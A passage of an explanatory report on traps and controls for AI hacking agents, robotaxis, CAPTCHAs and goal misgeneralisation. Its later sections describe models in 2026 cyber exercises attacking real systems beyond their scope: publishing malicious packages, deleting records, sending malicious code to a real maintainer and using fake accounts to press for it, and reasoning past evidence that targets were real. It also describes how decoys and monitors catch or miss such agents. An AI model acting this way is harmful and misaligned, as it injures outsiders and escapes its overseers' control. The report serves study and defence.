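AgentSnare left the real applications open to attack, and only half of the agents' actions went to the decoy. But 648 of the agents' 724 announcements of success were wrong because they relied on fake evidence from the decoy.

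The result of zero break-ins is less conclusive than it looks, because in 31 of the 60 pairings the agents couldn't break in even without a defence. If only the other 29 are informative, the true rate of break-ins could still be about 10%.

AgentSnare was also tested against the decoy-aware Rouxii agent, running on GPT-5.4. The agent broke into three of the 15 applications when they had no defence and none when AgentSnare protected them. It relied on fake evidence in 77.6% of its announcements, somewhat less than the 96.5% for an ordinary agent running on the same model.

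Wang, Yu and Sun (2026) had much less success with a related idea in *AgentTrap*. Their decoy also adapts its answers to the agent. Once the agent seems committed, the decoy requests its API key, a password that lets a program use a paid service. They tested eight hacking agents, each running on two models. The success rate of attacks on the real target fell only from 95.8% to 79.2%, and the decoy obtained the attacker's key in nine of 48 runs.

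All nine keys came from two agents running on DeepSeek models. The smaller DeepSeek model gave up the key in all six runs with those agents, and the larger one in three of six. Agents running on Claude models recognised the request as an attempt to steal the key and refused. Another agent, Strix, couldn't have revealed its key even if the trap had fooled it, because its hacking tools ran in a separate space with no access to the key.

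Claude Opus 4.8 was tested in both this trial and Tracebit's. Against AgentTrap, it reached the real target in eight of nine runs and never gave up its key. Against a context bomb, it never gained full admin access. The tasks differed, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they fit the idea that a capable model can be good at spotting a lie and still have a trained response that an outsider can trigger.

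### Getting an agent to identify itself

A decoy can also exploit an agent's goals with little deception. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built services that offer valuable passwords but require visitors to fill in forms first. Visitors must state which AI model is making the request and write a few short texts, such as a note explaining a planned change. Many ordinary computer systems have similar requirements.

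The researchers identified the model by its stated name if that seemed genuine, and otherwise by comparing the writing with samples from known models. On two traps, they picked the right model out of 15 in 90% to 92% of runs.

They also compared the form with a well-known prompt injection that asked for the same information. Agents gave the model's true name in 14 of 15 runs with the form and in none of 30 with the injection. Every agent that encountered the injection recognised it as a prompt injection. A newer injection might have done better. The agents didn't object to the form while they were attacking, because it looked like a normal step towards their goal.

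An attacker can tell an agent to give a false name on the form. Six models given this instruction used the false name in 92% of runs. Their writing style still identified the right model in 77% of the runs in which they lied. Knowing the model could help a defender choose a context bomb that works on it, but it doesn't stop an attack.

Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues call deception "a depreciating asset", because each use teaches attackers more about it. To keep up with attackers, the researchers have an AI model design new traps, test them in simulated attacks and ask the attacking agents afterwards whether they suspected anything. This method works only if the defender has access to the attacking models.

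### Whether a trap beats closing the door

In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) asked how much a decoy adds once a defender has fixed the underlying flaw. In the first test, an agent running on a small model ignored all the decoys, found a real key the system had leaked, and copied the protected records within six requests. It had no reason to explore the decoys because it already had what it needed.

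Ghifiardi then ran 60 sessions with another small model. The agent stole the records in all 20 sessions with the leak open and in none of the 20 with the leak closed. In the last 20, Ghifiardi replaced the leaked key with a fake one that raised an alarm when the agent used it. Again the agent stole nothing, and the alarm identified and blocked it 19 times. The fake key was good at catching the attacker but prevented no more thefts than closing the leak did. Similarly, Sydney residents found that weights on bin lids worked better against wild cockatoos than rubber snakes did.

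However, a defender can fix a vulnerability only if they know about it. Mantis assumes that they don't, and in that case a decoy might prevent an attack that repairs would not have stopped.

*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) describes another approach, which gives the agent no choice about entering the trap. Once a visitor has shown itself to be an attacker, a router sends all its later requests to an isolated copy of the service, so even a successful attack damages only the copy. The paper also cites work showing that agents can keep acting on false evidence after they have recognised the trap.

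Traps can also catch legitimate agents, just as some pest lures catch the wrong animals. In one of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate AI agent had the correct key in its instructions but used a fake one it had found, and the defence blocked it. The old assumption that only intruders touch decoys may therefore fail as more companies use AI agents for ordinary work. Ghifiardi recommends easily reversed responses, such as the 15-minute block in these tests.

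## Deployed systems: robotaxis, CAPTCHAs and agents in unfamiliar settings

Systems deployed in public encounter situations that nobody designed to trap them, and any passer-by can experiment on them. In San Francisco, people who wanted to stop driverless taxis found a way to do it without a computer.

### A traffic cone on the bonnet

In the summer of 2023, Google's sister company Waymo and General Motors' subsidiary Cruise ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. An anonymous group called Safe Street Rebel complained that the cars blocked buses and emergency vehicles. It posted a video telling people to put a traffic cone gently on the bonnet of an empty car. The campaign came just before a hearing that Fortune (2023) reported would probably let both companies run their taxis around the clock.

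LAist describes one of these protests, in which two masked people ran up to a car and set a cone on its bonnet. The car's side lights flashed orange and it stopped, and it would stay there until someone took the cone off. The group had done this dozens of times in a few months.

SFist (2023) was sceptical at first, because the video was made up of two- or three-second clips and could have left out failures. According to KQED, neither company would confirm that the trick worked or answer questions about why. The likely reason, given in Mission Local (2023), is that the cars treat cones as a sign of an emergency. Cruise's cars also tended to stop in other situations. Six months earlier, Fortune (2023) had reported the company's explanation that its cars sometimes "enter a fail state" and pause when they cannot determine the safest path.

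The cone meets the four conditions for control better than most laboratory tricks. Anyone can find it, it seems to have worked on both companies' cars, and protesters kept using it for months. The companies also had a good reason not to train the response away, because a cone usually marks a hole or a road crew, and a car that ignored cones would sooner or later hit someone. In this respect, stopping for cones resembles the trained refusals that context bombs set off.

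But the cone only stops a car, and each car needs its own. Waymo had about 100 cars on the streets and Cruise up to 300 at night, so stopping them all would have taken about 400 cones and people to place them.

### The power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But in some cases a car requests confirmation from a remote worker that it may go, and waits for the answer.

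This worked for the first few hours. Waymo (2026) told the state regulator that at about 5 pm requests rose well above normal and the answers came more slowly. Some cars sat at dark intersections waiting for answers. At about 5.55 pm Waymo suspended its service. It also sped up the return of cars to its depot, which it had begun at about 3 pm because of power cuts at its own facilities.

Such a system can fail suddenly when requests arrive faster than the remote workers can answer them. If the workers can answer 20 requests a minute, cars hardly wait when 15 arrive each minute. At 25, the backlog grows by five every minute, so after an hour 300 requests are waiting and the next car waits 15 minutes. The real numbers are unknown because Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how many remote workers it has for each car. The power cut caused the same uncertainty that a cone causes in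 one car, but in hundreds of cars that all depended on the same workers.

SFCTA, the county's transport authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but only 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. SFCTA's figure probably comes from Waymo's count of 1,593 stops, each lasting at least two minutes and recorded as needing outside help. That is about two stops per car. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, and more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself.

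Most crossings involved no long wait. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if all 1,593 stops had happened at such signals, they would have affected less than a quarter of the crossings.

The stops still did harm. A halt is safest when other traffic can get around it, but Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire itself. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stanford CIS, the university's internet law centre, pointed out that some stalled robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis. Clearing them may have required moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

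### Making the cars less hesitant

Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks early on, out of caution, and that they no longer suited a fleet of this size. It can now mark an area as having no power, which gives every car there the reason the signals are dark and reduces requests. An alert also warns staff when requests suddenly rise. Later training for emergency dispatchers and a system for ranking urgent problems were meant to speed up human responses.

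The first change makes the cars less cautious about one kind of doubt. Signal detection theory supports this if most of the requests were false alarms, and the 7,000 crossings suggest that they were. The change would not help much in a different disaster. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told reporters that regulators should now require proof that the cars could handle an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). An earthquake could put rubble on the roads and cut off the remote workers at the same time.

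The state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), asked for more information. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved Waymo's expansion that August, after the company had described its procedures for major disruptions. San Diego's transit agency had warned that stalled cars could block its trolley tracks. The regulator's staff replied that the Department of Motor Vehicles was responsible for road safety.

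People can also stop a robotaxi service without causing driving errors. Fortune (2026) describes a prank in which 50 people ordered Waymos to the same dead-end street at once. The cars backed up, and the company disabled rides until the next morning. Each order looked normal on its own, so training the cars on more unusual streets would not have prevented the disruption.

Sometimes the cars have failed to stop when they should have. In June 2026 Waymo recalled about 3,900 robotaxis because they could drive into closed construction lanes on motorways. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* notes that Waymo's cars had begun using motorways less than a year before. Waymo had issued another recall a month earlier after robotaxis drove into floodwater, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Recalls About 3,900 Robotaxis After Some Drove Into 'Freeway Construction Zones'* (2026). A rule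 to halt when unsure protects people only if the car detects that something is wrong, which it may not do in an unfamiliar setting.

### CAPTCHAs and the shrinking gap in perception

Website owners have long tried to stop programs by exploiting what the programs couldn't do. A CAPTCHA is a test that most people should pass and most programs should fail. In *CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security* (2003), Luis von Ahn, Manuel Blum and colleagues argued that such a test would be useful whether it kept programs out or was beaten, because a program that beat it would have solved a hard problem in AI.

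Early CAPTCHAs showed distorted words. In 2003 Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik published a program that read the words in one common version 92% of the time, but only 33% of the time in a harder one. Ten years later, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues at Google trained a network to read house numbers in street photographs. The same method solved the hardest distorted text from reCAPTCHA, Google's own service, 99.8% of the time.

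Many sites moved to grids of photographs in which visitors had to pick every square with a traffic light or a bus. Suphannee Sivakorn and colleagues solved about 71% of these puzzles automatically in 2016, and Andreas Plesner and colleagues solved all of them in 2024 with an ordinary object detector.

People had not improved in the meantime. In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023), Andrew Searles and colleagues timed 1,400 people and compared them with programs from earlier research. The first two rows below show their results. The last row comes from *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), a benchmark of 20 kinds of interactive puzzle, such as dragging pieces into place or counting objects.

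| Test | People | Programs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distorted text | 50–84% correct, in 9–15 seconds | 99.8%, in under a second |
| Grid of photographs | 81%, in 15–26 seconds | 85%, in 17.5 seconds |
| Interactive puzzles | 93.3% | 40% |

By 2023, people were more likely than these programs to misread the distorted text. People again did better than agents on the 2025 puzzles, where the best agent, running on OpenAI's o3, scored 40% that spring. Several generations of stronger models have since replaced o3, so that score is a poor guide to what agents can do now.

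Even a CAPTCHA that no program could solve would not keep attackers out, because they can pay people to solve it. Marti Motoyama and colleagues found in 2010 that services offering this charged as little as a dollar per thousand CAPTCHAs.

Most replacements for these tests don't depend on perception. Since 2018, Google has offered a version of reCAPTCHA that shows no puzzle and scores visitors on their behavior. Other replacements check the visitor's browser or device, or require a phone number. These checks can still fail, but requiring a phone number, like putting weights on a bin lid, works even on a visitor that understands the obstacle.

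### The agent that ran past the coin

CAPTCHAs stop programs that lack a skill. A harder problem arises when a system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard demonstration of this problem.

Researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles. The agent earned its reward by reaching a coin, which was always at the far right end of the level during training. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still jumped over the obstacles and avoided the monsters, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

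In training, "get the coin" and "get to the end" had led to the same behaviour and reward, so nothing had taught the agent to prefer the first. In this failure, called *goal misgeneralisation*, a system stays competent in a new setting but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. When the researchers randomised the coin's position in a small share of the training levels, the agent went for the coin much more often.

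The experiment also shows why a lure can fail. A coin would not have steered this agent, because the coin was not the cue it followed.

CoinRun is old by AI standards, and its agent could only play that game. In 2026, capable general systems also kept acting competently in settings their developers had not planned for. They mostly pursued the goal people had given them, but they misjudged where they were and whom they could attack.

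### Models that took the internet for a simulation

Anthropic described four such cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). In each one, a Claude model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a piece of secret data. The model was told that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a mistake in the set-up.

Claude Mythos 5 got onto the internet within about 30 actions. It decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public store that most Python software comes from, hoping its target would install it. It then spent more than 1,300 actions trying to get a PyPI account. It tried many email providers, looked for a phone number and searched for cryptocurrency to pay for one, before finding a free email service that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen outside machines, probably all security companies' scanners,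 installed the package, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to enter a real company's database. The registration barriers delayed the model for most of the run, longer than the unfamiliar setting did.

The model had plenty of evidence that the internet was real. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the run without its context, the copies judged 79% of the output to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly made that judgment for about 1% of its actions. It once wrote that PyPI's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet", but rejected the idea one action later.

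A firm starting assumption could excuse part of this, since the separate copies had not read that there was no internet access. Suppose the model began 99.9% sure that everything was simulated, and each sign was ten times more likely on the real internet than in a simulation. After one sign, it should still be 99% sure of the simulation. After three independent signs it should be at about 50%, and after five, 99% sure that the internet was real. The signs weren't fully independent, because a good simulation would fake many of them together, but the run lasted nearly 1,900 actions.

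Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, adding signs that the systems were real. The share of replays in which the model mentioned that possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without the signs. It stopped uploading the package by that route only when a line was added stating outright that the machine was on the public internet and was not a replica. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

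A direct order worked, but its effect faded within a few turns. The model stopped 90% of the time when a reminder to attack only the named systems was the last thing it had read, 55% of the time with one further turn in between, and 40% with three. Anyone relying on a message to stop such a system would have to deliver it at the right moment.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack, because the company had the same name as the fictional one and was reachable from the exercise. It downloaded users' data and deleted records. In replays, it was much less likely to proceed when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

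These false beliefs can also mislead the monitors meant to catch them. One Anthropic monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably in tests.

### Telling the model that its target was a real person

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July 2026. It had deliberately left internet access on and switched some safety filters off (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). It tested seven models in 122 runs (iTnews, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*). Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise in nine of its 43 runs (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). In the worst of these,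 it sent malicious code to the maintainer of a real software project and created fake accounts to press for its approval. AISI (2026) reported that no harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed this run in a simulation. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers stopped the run just before the attack and edited the summary, adding up to 16 statements or hints that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four edits, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds, but it still attacked in every replay even with all 16.

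The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and the model attacked in 3 of 25 replays. So an explicit prohibition prevented most attacks, which the 16 facts had failed to do, though with so few replays the true attack rate could be as high as about 30%.

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect the model of "motivated reasoning", because all the clearly invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, the model took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, even though many human programmers keep such files.

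They also ran eight models through 100 other simulated exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The last column shows the main explanation found in each model's reasoning when it did not try.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
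| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Obstacles protect people less as models improve. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, mostly because it expected to fail. Attack rates rose from GPT-5.5 to Sol and then Astra, and from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5. The researchers think greater ability may be part of the reason. In one run, Mythos 5 gave up on creating an account because of a CAPTCHA. Another model was simulating the websites' responses in that exercise, so this doesn't show that a real CAPTCHA would have stopped it.

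The newest Claude models' low attack rates are encouraging but hard to interpret, because those models suspected far more often that someone was testing their conduct, and that suspicion generally led them not to attack. Mythos 5 mentioned this suspicion in only 2% of runs. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, and still attacked in about a third. A model that believes a setting is fake can therefore either hold back or go ahead, depending on why it thinks the setting was faked.

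### Giving a model a way to stop

A robotaxi that is unsure can pause and ask for help, but the models in these tests often had no approved way to abandon their task. In Anthropic's fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to end its task.

In another case, Anthropic was able to test whether a way out would have helped. An internal research model's target shut down automatically during an exercise, and the model went looking for it. The model decided that the internet was a sealed replica and broke into its neighbours' systems. It stopped when it recognised a real company's name, but that was partly luck. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

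Anthropic then changed the instructions to let the model end the task without penalty by using a command and giving a valid reason. In replays from the point where the target had disappeared, the model used the command within four turns every time. In replays from a later point, when it was already reasoning about whether the internet was real, it used the command within ten turns only 40% of the time.
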